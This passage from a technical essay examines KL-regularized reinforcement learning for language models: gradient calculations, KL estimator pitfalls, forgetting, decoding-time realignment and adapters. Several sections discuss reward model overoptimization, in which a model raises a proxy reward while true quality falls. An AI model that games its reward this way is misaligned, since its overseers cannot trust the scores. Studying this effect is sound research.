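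Korbak, Perez and Buckley support their view with what they call a "double dissociation". The term comes from neuropsychology, where it usually describes patients with opposite deficits. If one patient can speak but not understand speech and another can understand speech but not speak, the brain probably has partly separate systems for the two abilities. Korbak et al. argue that reward maximization without divergence minimization produces degenerate text, while divergence minimization without reward maximization works well. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, and that calling it reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

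Their example of minimizing a divergence without maximizing a reward is Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). It also trains a model towards a target distribution, but it minimizes the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. The average is then over answers from the target instead of the model's own answers, and the objective no longer amounts to maximizing an expected reward.

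Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. In six tasks, the model had to produce text with a given feature, such as positive sentiment or the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 of its original samples. Training on reward alone quickly achieved the feature, but the model moved far from the original and its texts became much less varied. With a KL penalty, the model moved less far, but variety still fell and training was very unstable. With GDC, the model stayed closer to the original and its texts stayed varied.

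These results support the first half of the argument better than the second. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also minimizes a divergence, and it did worse than GDC, so minimizing a divergence was not enough. In at least one setting, GDC also needed a technique borrowed from reinforcement learning. With batches of 256 samples, the plain version never got the word "amazing" into half of its texts, but a version with a baseline, which reduces noise, did so after about a million samples. GDC does not maximize expected reward, but it still uses information about which outputs people want. It scores outputs through its target, which multiplies the original model's probabilities by an exponential of weighted features.

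Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as other researchers had found. They also acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β.

Even if the double dissociation is entirely sound, it compares training methods, whereas the neuropsychological version compares damage to different parts of a brain. The equivalent for a language model would be to disable different parts of one trained network, which none of the GPT-2 experiments does. Exactly the same posterior can be reached from a uniform prior with different evidence, so the posterior doesn't keep prior and evidence apart, although those words can suggest that it does.

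### The split that engineers can act on

A good reply to this algebra is that the usual way of dividing the objective is privileged because it matches the things that went into training. The reference model is a file of weights, and the reward model is another file or a checking program, whereas nobody trained a network to output log(π0/μ) for a uniform μ. Engineers can also replace either the reference model or the reward model without changing the other.

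The two versions are equivalent at β = 1, but they give different results if β changes and the rewards stay fixed. If β is halved to 0.5, the original rewards and the real reference model give an ideal optimum of 0.092, 0.193 and 0.715. The rewritten rewards of 0.742, 0.489 and 0.796 and a uniform reference give about 0.368, 0.222 and 0.410. Doubling the reward's relative weight therefore has a different effect in each version, and they agree again only if the rewritten rewards are recalculated for the new β.

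Yang and colleagues make practical use of this. In ordinary distillation their third model cancels out, so it doesn't matter which model they use. The third model no longer cancels once they multiply the reward by a factor other than 1. When they trained a small student on a larger teacher with a factor above 1, the student did better if the third model was the teacher before its reinforcement learning than if it was the student's starting model.

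Two procedures with the same ideal optimum can also train different models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, in which the current model periodically replaces the reference model. In the ideal case, k rounds at a given β reach the same optimum as one round at β/k. In the three-answer example, the reference model after one round at β = 1 is (0.353, 0.274, 0.373), and a second round reaches the β = 0.5 optimum. The prior in the second round includes part of what counted as reward in the first.

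In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β reached equivalent reward model scores, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward, which the reward model only approximates. The argument from the ideal optimum cannot explain this difference, so the paper tries to explain it by the course of optimization.

The reply therefore justifies a causal account of training. On this account, if a model avoids a phrase because the reward model scored it low, then training with the same reference model and a different reward model would have had a different result. A formula with a uniform μ doesn't justify this kind of claim, because training never used a uniform model that could have been replaced. The reply also gives researchers a reason to look inside a network for traces of π0 and r first.

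Evidence that two terms in a fine-tuning objective have separate effects does not show that the trained network's weights have a separate part for each term. Similarly, a farmer can vary seed and fertilizer separately and measure what each contributes to the harvest, but a stalk of wheat does not have a seed part and a fertilizer part.

*Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward as its own network, separate from the pretrained model, and adds the two networks' outputs. The same reward network can later be attached to a newer pretrained model with the same vocabulary. Swapping either network changes the combined output immediately.

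## What each term does to the weights during training

In the causal account of training, each term of the objective affects the finished model through the weight updates. Both contributions can be calculated exactly in the three-answer example.

### Two gradients that cancel

Suppose a model consists of one logit z for each of the answers A, B and C, so that its logits are its only weights. Raising the logit of answer k raises the probability of k by π(k) · (1 − π(k)) per unit and lowers the probability of every other answer y by π(y) · π(k). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient of the expected reward:

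∂E[r]/∂z(k) = π(k) · ( r(k) − E[r] )

An answer's logit goes up if its reward is higher than the model's current average, and the size of the change is proportional to how often the model already gives that answer.

The calculation for the KL divergence is the same, with log(π/π0) in place of the reward, except for one extra piece that arises because log π itself changes with the logits. It is the same term that averaged to zero when the penalty was folded into the reward, so it drops out here too. That leaves

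∂KL/∂z(k) = π(k) · ( log( π(k)/π0(k) ) − KL )

The penalty's contribution to the update is −β times this. With β = 1, the contributions at four points are:

| Model's distribution (A, B, C) | Reward's contribution | Penalty's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | −0.280, 0.120, 0.160 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.280, 0.120, 0.160 |
| After one step: 0.607, 0.259, 0.135 | −0.320, 0.122, 0.198 | 0.099, −0.061, −0.037 | −0.222, 0.061, 0.161 |
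| π*: 0.353, 0.274, 0.373 | −0.360, −0.005, 0.365 | 0.360, 0.005, −0.365 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Too far: 0.100, 0.200, 0.700 | −0.160, −0.120, 0.280 | 0.311, 0.234, −0.545 | 0.151, 0.114, −0.265 |

The penalty contributes nothing at the start because the model still matches the reference model. It appears after the first step and then grows. At the ideal optimum, the gradients of the reward and the KL divergence are both about (−0.360, −0.005, 0.365). The update subtracts one from the other, so the logits stop moving. If the model overshoots, the penalty outweighs the reward and the logits move back.

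At the optimum, the two terms pull the weights in exactly opposite directions. Their pulls on a given answer can also change during training. B's reward is always 1, but the reward term raises B's logit at the start, when the average reward is 0.4, and lowers it slightly at the optimum, when the average is 1.02.

Each contribution exists only while a training program calculates it. After training, nothing has to maintain the balance. A logit stored in a file keeps its value because nobody rewrites it.

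In a real network, the two terms balance even less exactly. One weight affects the answers to many prompts, so each update adds up the contributions from all of them. If one prompt pushes a weight up by 0.2 and another pushes it down by 0.2, the weight doesn't change, even though neither prompt is at its own optimum. Many runs also end after a planned number of steps, while the contributions are still out of balance.

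### A penalty that does not pull

The gradients above assume a sum over all possible answers. A real training program has to estimate the KL divergence from tokens that the model has sampled, and two estimators are in common use. If ρ = π0/π is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token, they are

K1 = −log ρ
K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 is the difference in log-probabilities. K3 adds ρ − 1, which averages to zero over the model's own samples and usually makes the estimate less noisy. At the ideal optimum in the three-answer example, K1 is −0.684, 0.316 or 1.316, depending on which answer the model samples, and K3 is 0.298, 0.045 or 0.584. Both average to the true value of 0.335.

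A program can subtract either estimate from the reward as a fixed number, as in the single-term form of the objective, or put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it. PPO for RLHF traditionally subtracts it from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a critic-free algorithm, popularized putting it in the loss, with K3 as the estimator.

Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the second placement usually gives the wrong gradient. Changing the weights affects the average KL by changing both how often the model samples each answer and the estimate attached to each answer. Standard software cannot differentiate through the sampling, so it accounts only for the change in the estimate.

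With K1, that change is the extra piece that was zero in the derivation. The reference model is frozen, so the derivative of log π − log π0 is the derivative of log π alone. If the model at the ideal optimum samples A, the gradient of K1 with respect to the three logits is (0.647, −0.274, −0.373). For B it is (−0.353, 0.726, −0.373), and for C it is (−0.353, −0.274, 0.627). Weighting these by their sampling probabilities, 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, gives zero in every position.

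K1 in the loss therefore exerts no training pull on average, whatever the value of β. The program loads the reference model, runs it on every answer and logs a correct estimate of the KL divergence, but π0 does not affect the weights. Someone who saw a reward term, a penalty term and a positive β in the code could wrongly conclude that training pulled the model towards π0.

K3 in the loss does pull, but the whole pull comes from ρ − 1, the part that somebody added to reduce noise. Its average gradient is that of KL(π0‖π), with the two distributions in the opposite order from the objective. In the three-answer example this gradient is π − π0, which at the intended optimum is (−0.347, 0.074, 0.273) and does not cancel the reward's (−0.360, −0.005, 0.365). Training moves on and settles where

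π(y) = β · π0(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. For β = 1, λ is about 2.195 and the distribution is (0.319, 0.167, 0.514). C gets 51% of the probability instead of 37%, with the same reward, reference model and β.

Tang and Munos call this regularizing effect "completely incidental", and a small variation on K3 illustrates this. Multiplying ρ − 1 by any constant c still gives an unbiased estimate of the same KL divergence, but the average gradient becomes c times as large. With c = 0 the estimate is K1, and the pull toward the reference model disappears. With c = −1 the loss would still equal the correct KL on average, but training on it would push the model away from the reference model.

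K3 in the reward fails in another way. Suppose the model now gives A a probability of only 0.001, against 0.7 in the reference model. K1 for A is about −6.55, so subtracting it from the reward gives A a bonus and encourages the model to give A more often. K3 for A is about 692, so subtracting it heavily penalizes the model whenever it gives A, the reference model's most likely answer.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems. A checker verified the final answers, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

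| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Result when the current model wrote the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π0), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π‖π0) minus KL(π0‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π0‖π), token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss and β at 0.05, Qwen trained stably and scored about as well as a run with no penalty, as expected from the algebra. At β = 1 it became unstable. Llama stayed stable only at β = 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term, although zero on average, adds noise to each update, and that a larger β multiplies this noise. K3 in the reward led to collapse in both models at every β they tried.

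Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. In both versions, a smaller β gave better performance, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best.

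The difference between the estimators is easy to miss when the model stays close to its starting point, because the two orders of the KL divergence are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001 and found that K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave almost the same trade-off between reward and KL. K1 in the loss needed the most KL for a given reward at any β. When they used the penalty alone to train the same model towards a much larger one that was far from it at the start, K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

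### Early stopping and the penalty

In the runs with K1 in the loss, the code contained a term meant to pull the model toward its starting point, but it had no such effect. Models can also stay close to their starting point when the code contains no such term.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provided the first careful evidence on what the penalty contributes, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how far one can optimize against an imperfect reward model before the true quality of the answers falls. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at that scale, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then used PPO to train language models against a proxy. This let them score every answer with both the proxy and the gold model.

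As training went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, as measured by KL. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL. The researchers compare this effect to early stopping, since training without a penalty and ending the run sooner could have reached the same point on the curve.

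This equivalence covers only the gold score. At equal KL, the penalized models had a higher proxy score than the unpenalized ones without a higher gold score, so the two kinds of training must have produced different distributions over answers. The penalty therefore affects the finished model's behaviour, but changing the learning rate or batch size would also do so.

Every run in the comparison was also restrained to some degree. PPO limits how much the model can change relative to a recent copy of itself, and Gao and colleagues point out that this acts as an implicit penalty that also slows drift from the starting model. They could not explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. But because the copy is only a few updates old, the reference point moves during training, so the implicit penalty cannot provide a lasting comparison with π0.

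They also warned that the early-stopping result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and later work supports the warning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared reference resets with a schedule that kept the reference model fixed and lowered β from round to round, so that each round had the same ideal optimum as the corresponding round with resets. The schedule did notably better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The proposed reason is that a reset keeps the model near the good region found in the previous round, where the reward model is reliable. In that setting, at least, the way a program applies the penalty changes the true reward, which early stopping alone would not explain.

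*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why distance should matter so much. In its model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting model chooses among admissible answers without information about their rewards. A trained model whose average KL from the starting model is at most K can gain at most σ · √(2K) in true reward, which is two standard deviations when K = 2. The bound contains no β and applies to every training method, with or without a penalty. Because it is only an upper limit, one method may still gain more reward than another at the same distance.

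### Models that stay close without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with GRPO and no KL penalty on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same prompts by supervised fine-tuning, with answers from stronger models for the mathematics and science tasks. They repeated this with dozens of settings and measured how much each model had forgotten on six benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming.

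Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task while scores on the old ones hardly changed. Supervised models reached similar scores on the new task only by doing worse on the old ones. The same contrast appeared in a simulated robot that learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers.

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different distributions over the labels solved the task perfectly. They then trained the network further on the digits only and tested it on the clothes. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task, predicted the loss of accuracy on clothes with an R² of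 0.96, meaning that a simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation. The size of the change in the weights was a much weaker predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

The reinforcement-learning runs had moved less far in KL, although nothing in their objective penalized distance. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so training can only reinforce what it already produces with some frequency. A supervised model has to imitate whatever answers it receives, however unlikely it was to produce them before.

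They also compared methods that separate this factor from another difference, that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from other models' correct and incorrect answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

In the three-answer example, suppose a checker accepts B and C and rejects A. A model passes every check if it answers B two thirds of the time and C one third, or if it always answers C. The first distribution keeps the reference model's 2:1 ratio of B to C and has a KL divergence from that model of log(1/0.3), about 1.20. The second has a divergence of 2.30. A supervised model whose teacher always writes C will end up at the second distribution, while reinforcement learning starts from a model that writes B twice as often as C.

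Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, an idealized form of policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect solution. Each round samples answers, discards the wrong ones and refits the model almost exactly to the rest. The theorem describes a tendency of this kind of training and does not predict where a given run will end. As the researchers note, real neural networks do not satisfy the proof's geometric conditions. Ordinary gradient steps also differ from complete refits, even in the smallest case. By the formula for the reward's gradient, the first step raises B's logit by 0.14 and C's by 0.07, so B gains on C and their 2:1 ratio is lost.

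Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse weight updates in their reinforcement learning runs to rounding. They stored weights in a 16-bit format, in which very small changes disappear. With a 32-bit format, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. Other researchers had also reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a network's weights, which could naturally be read as evidence that the network has a separate part for reward.

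After reinforcement learning, the models' internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs stayed very similar to the original model's, with a similarity score of 0.94, compared with 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. A trained model can therefore remain very similar internally to its starting model even when training never compares the two.

### With the penalty and without it

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning without a penalty to supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) make the more direct comparison between GRPO with β = 0.05 and GRPO with β = 0. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. They then tested each model on the other tasks and on safety.

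The two versions of GRPO had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting, except that Llama models learning instruction following did better with the penalty. Both versions were far from the supervised results. When Llama 3.1 8B learned Countdown from a larger model's answers, it gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and its other scores rose slightly.

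These runs also help answer the objection about PPO's implicit penalty. Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after it wrote each batch of answers, so the mechanism that limits departures from a recent copy never took effect. The unpenalized models still kept their old abilities.

There is less agreement on why. Chen and colleagues also think that training on its own answers protects the model, and they found that supervised training causes much less forgetting if the model writes a new set of training answers before each pass through the data. But distance and forgetting were less closely linked in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. After supervised training on general knowledge with its own initial answers, Qwen 1.5B had a KL divergence of 3.0 and had lost 14 points on other tasks. After GRPO on Countdown, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 but had lost only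 0.9 points. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the KL was measured on different tasks, but distance alone clearly does not determine how much a model forgets.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports something similar in a small experiment. By another measure, a harsh supervised run and an on-policy distillation run ended almost equally far from the original model, but the supervised run retained about 83% of its earlier performance and the distillation run 95%.

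Other researchers doubt that using the model's own answers is decisive. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) independently varied the source of the answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate while training small models to imitate larger ones. The learning rate governed both forgetting and the sparsity of the updates, while the source of the answers did not necessarily play a central role. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to the way supervised training fits a task's style as well as its content. In its simplified classifier, fitting stylistic preferences among equally correct answers shifts the boundary between right and wrong ones. Exact policy gradients avoid this shift if the correct answers start out equally likely.

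It is too early to say which explanation is right, but the inference from two terms to two processes depends more on what the explanations have in common. The source of the training answers, the learning rate and the fitting of style can all affect how much of the starting model survives, and none of them is a penalty for moving away from it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also finds that in ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, across models and settings, the model stayed within a limited KL distance of its start until it began to overfit. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as that distance grew, though less so in larger models.

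Dymetman observes that at β = 0 the objective omits the base model and so allows catastrophic forgetting. This describes the objective correctly, but the base model still affects training through the initial weights and through the answers that the model samples from the first step onwards. Training with this objective can therefore still produce a network that closely resembles the base model.

### Recipes that drop the term

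Developers also omit the KL penalty in practice. Lambert describes agent-training recipes without a KL term. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 system for large-scale reinforcement learning, whose developers argue against any KL penalty so that the model can explore more and training needs less memory. Shah and colleagues also observe that Prime-RL, a widely used training library, seems to have removed its KL term. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works from 2025 that report better performance without the penalty.

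Researchers disagree about whether to remove the penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls removing it "often unwise", because a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs and rarely receives rewards. The penalty helps prevent incoherent text, but a fixed reference model limits how far the model can improve. The paper's goal is a constraint that prevents collapse without holding the model to its starting point.

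Shah and colleagues found that the penalty clearly helped in asynchronous training, where older copies of the model write answers while the current one is learning. Large training systems often run this way to save time. Without a penalty, training Qwen3-4B on Countdown asynchronously was unstable. A penalty with β = 0.005 stabilized it, whether they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics were similar.

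The KL term can determine whether a run produces a usable model at all. It keeps updates small enough for the model to keep learning, whereas without it, large updates based on outdated answers can ruin the weights. This effect on training is the best reason to think the term matters. The resulting weights differ from those of a failed run, but this explanation doesn't require them to contain a copy of the reference model or a mechanism that compares the current answer with it.

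Shenfeld and colleagues tested this more directly in their toy task by training a second network, with supervision, on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning. The student matched its teacher's accuracy on both the new task and the old one, within noise. They conclude that forgetting depends on the model's final distribution, not on how training reached it.

Chen and colleagues did the same with language models, using answers generated during a GRPO run. The students learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than models trained with GRPO itself.

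Chen and colleagues' standard GRPO runs had a reward term and a KL penalty with β = 0.05, while the students' loss had one term. If the number of terms determined the number of processes at inference, the GRPO models would run two and the students one, even though they behave almost alike. The models may differ internally, but the students, trained with no reward model, reference model or β, learned nearly everything that the two-term objective had taught.

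## Systems that do run two processes when they generate text

Chen and colleagues' GRPO models and the student models that copied them generate text with one network and one forward pass per token. Other systems run two networks for every token and combine the results. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived one such system from the KL-regularized objective. Its reference model runs at inference, so it shows what two processes would consist of.

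### Decoding-time realignment

A good value of β is hard to choose in advance, so developers usually train several models with different values and keep the best. This is expensive for large models. With decoding-time realignment (DeRa), they train one model at one β and keep the reference model in memory alongside it. They can then choose λ for each prompt to approximate a model trained at β/λ.

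The derivation starts from the ideal optimum. Dividing β by λ multiplies the exponent by λ:

π*(y; β/λ) = π0(y) · exp( λ · r(y)/β ) / Z′

Z′ again makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum at the original β already contains the reward, because exp( r(y)/β ) = Z · π*(y; β) / π0(y). Substituting this gives a formula without the reward, where ∝ means "equal after rescaling":

π*(y; β/λ) ∝ π0(y) · ( π*(y; β) / π0(y) )^λ = π*(y; β)^λ · π0(y)^(1−λ)

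In the three-answer example, the optimum at β = 1 is (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). For λ = 2, we square these probabilities and divide by the reference probabilities, which gives about 0.178, 0.376 and 1.389. Rescaling gives (0.092, 0.193, 0.715), exactly the optimum at β = 0.5.

Since Z′, like Z, is out of reach for a real language model, Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time and use the trained network in place of the ideal optimum. In terms of logits, the powers become multiplication and the product becomes a sum:

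next-token probabilities = softmax( λ · h(aligned) + (1 − λ) · h(reference) )

Here h stands for a network's logits, and "aligned" means the fine-tuned model. For each token, both networks process the same text and return their logits. A program combines the two sets of logits, samples a token and adds it to the text that both networks process next.

The logits for Paris, Lyon and Nice from the earlier example were 3, 1 and 0 in the fine-tuned model and 1, 2 and 0 in the reference model. DeRa would combine them as follows:

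| λ | Combined logits | Probabilities | Imitates training at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | Infinite β |
| 0.5 | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 2β |
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | β |
| 2 | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | β/2 |

At λ = 1, DeRa gives the reference logits a weight of zero, so its output is exactly that of the fine-tuned model. An engineer could shut down the reference network without changing any probability.

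### How good the approximation is

Working token by token introduces an error, because the ideal probability of a token depends on an average over everything that could follow. Suppose the reference model begins an answer with X or Y, each half the time. After Y the reward is always 1, and after X it is 0 or 2 with equal probability. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 4.19 after X and 2.72 after Y, so the optimum begins with X 61% of the time. At β = 0.5, the averages of exp(2r) are 27.8 and 7.39, and the share of X rises to 79%. DeRa with λ = 2 instead squares the β = 1 averages, which gives 17.6 and 7.39, so X gets only 70%. The error is smaller with λ = 0.5, where DeRa gives X 55% and the correct share is 53%.

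Liu and colleagues measured the error in practice by training separate models at the β values that DeRa was approximating. In the simplest test, a small summarization model received a reward of 0 for summaries within a set range of lengths and −1 for all others. DeRa and the retrained models received similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths.

They then trained a larger model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10. They used another language model, PaLM 2, to compare summaries of 1,000 posts, and DeRa's results agreed well with those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1. But when they measured how often a model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people had preferred, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as λ increased.

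DeRa's predictions were also good enough to guide training. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained at β = 0.1, a sweep over λ suggested that doubling β would reduce conversation quality only slightly. When Liu and colleagues retrained the model at β = 0.2, its score on a conversation benchmark fell from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 12.7% to 30.0%.

DeRa needs about twice the time and memory of ordinary generation. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of the two networks instead of their logits. This version uses the same λ and needs only one forward pass, but it performed worse. Averaging the weights of two networks with nonlinear layers does not generally average their outputs.

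*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the reference and aligned models each give a normal distribution over slightly less noisy images, and the program mixes the two. If their variances are equal, the mean of the mixture is λ times the aligned mean plus 1 − λ times the reference mean. For λ between 0 and 1, the results differed from those of retrained models by an average of 0.00036 on PickScore, a measure of how much people would like an image. That is about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014, so the match is good but less impressive than it looks from the raw number. Raising λ well above 1 made the images worse.

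### Three conditions for two processes

DeRa runs two processes in a sense that we can state as three conditions:

1. The system computes two intermediate quantities on the way to its output.
2. Someone can alter either quantity and leave the other as it was.
3. A rule combines the two quantities, so that altering one changes the output as the rule predicts.

In DeRa, the quantities are two sets of logits. If an engineer replaces the reference network with the unrelated network from the earlier example, whose logits for the three cities are 0, 0 and 4, the aligned logits are still 3, 1 and 0. At λ = 0.5, the combined logits change from (2, 1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0.5, 2), and Nice becomes the most likely token. At λ = 1, the first two conditions still hold, but the third fails in practice because the system computes the reference logits without using them.

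The second condition has to apply at a single step, with the text so far held fixed. Over a whole answer, changing one network changes which tokens the program samples, and the other network also takes those tokens as input.

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they usually cannot see the parts of a mental process. Sternberg (2011), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, looks for pairs of experimental manipulations that each change a different part of a process without changing the other. Researchers who can measure only the process as a whole usually also have to confirm a rule for how the parts combine. Henson, in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, replies that additive effects of two manipulations on such an overall measure do not show whether there is more than one module. For example, a bathroom scale with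 a single spring shows the combined weight of a book and a bag. A language model's final logits are also an overall measure, which is why the first condition requires the intermediate quantities themselves.

Several recent systems meet all three conditions. *RAST* (2025) uses the same kind of three-network addition as Mitchell and colleagues, with a small model trained by reinforcement learning. In its illustration, the addition raises the probability of "instead", which often marks a change of approach, but has little effect on a word like "of".

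Portable Reward Tuning has a separate reward network, so it comes closest to the popular picture of pretraining plus reward. Chijiwa and colleagues prove that if only the pretrained model changes, and the new one is within a small KL divergence ε of the old one, the combined distribution moves by a divergence of at most order √ε, provided that no reward is too far above the rest.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) guides Llama-3.1-8B with logits from a smaller, safety-trained model. In one experiment, researchers replaced only the smaller model with its base version, which is the same size but has no safety training. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 69.4% on one benchmark and from 61.4% to 35.2% on another. Changing only the smaller model's instructions also changed the refusal rate. But the base version still raised refusals by 25 to 52 percentage points, which the paper attributes to how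 the system selects among candidate continuations, so the rule that joins two processes can have a large effect of its own.

### One network trained to copy two

Image generators often use a technique with almost the same formula as DeRa. In classifier-free guidance, a diffusion model makes two predictions at each step, one with the user's prompt and one without it. A program then combines them as

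(1 + w) · x(with prompt) − w · x(without prompt)

where w sets the strength of the guidance. With λ = 1 + w, this is DeRa's rule. Both predictions can come from the same weights, run once with the prompt and once with an empty one, so two processes do not require two separate networks. Manujith and colleagues use guidance for both the reference model and the aligned model, which makes four predictions per step.

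In *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) trained a single student network to produce the combined prediction directly. The student receives w as an additional input, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the teacher's combined prediction. The student needs one pass per step instead of two. A second stage of training also reduced the number of steps.

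On small ImageNet images, the teacher ran for 1,024 steps with two predictions per step, while one version of the student ran for 16 steps with one prediction per step. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower scores are better. At w = 1, the student scored 9.99 and the teacher 9.84. At w = 4, the student scored 26.5 and the teacher 23.9.

The student's output is therefore nearly the same as that of a system with two processes, at least at moderate guidance. The student itself might form both predictions internally and combine them, or it might compute the result in some other way. Either could result from training, which compared only the final outputs. The adjustable w is not good evidence for two parts either. Raising it produces images like those from a system that gives more weight to one prediction, but in the student w is just another input, like the prompt.

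Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, did the same with DeRa. They started with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and a version of it that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning. They combined the two models' logits and trained the original model to match the resulting probabilities. After 200 training steps with λ = 1.5, the newly trained model solved 41.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30.0% for the original and 37.5% for the improved version. Across three benchmarks, it also used 37% fewer tokens than the original. After training, it runs without the two models that supplied the logits.

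A model trained on the KL-regularized objective is in a similar position, since its training target also has two ingredients.

Zhu and colleagues also built a single model that clearly runs two processes. They copied the bottom layer of a language model, initialized the copy to pass its input on unchanged, and trained only this extra layer. At inference, the input follows one path with the extra layer and one without it. Both paths go through the same later layers and produce separate logits, which the program combines with λ as in DeRa. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 3.6% at λ = 0 to 14.0% at 0.5, 24.4% at 1 and 34.3% at 2.

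The two paths share most of their weights, so editing a later layer would affect both. But the system stores each path's intermediate results separately, doubling the size of the cache, so someone could alter the results on one path without changing the other. When Zhu and colleagues merged the paths in the early layers instead of at the logits, the model often produced only rows of exclamation marks.

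### Adapters: separate files, mixed effects

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, seems to give an ordinary fine-tuned model two separate parts. The method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each layer that it adapts. If W holds a layer's original weights and A and B are the small matrices, then for an input x the layer computes

xW + xAB

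The adapter can be kept in its own file, and switching it off recovers the original model. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an adapter like this on a reward with a KL penalty. One could naturally describe W as the reference model and AB as the part that increases reward.

Within a single layer, all three conditions hold. The layer computes xW and xAB, someone can change either one, and addition joins them. But the two contributions generally no longer add after the next nonlinear step, which in many networks replaces negative numbers with zero. If the original weights contribute −2 and the adapter contributes 3, the result is 1, although separately they would give 0 and 3. The adapter has raised the result from 0 to 1. If the original weights contributed 1 instead, the same adapter would raise the result from 1 to 4. The adapter's effect on everything that follows therefore depends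 on what the original weights have computed.

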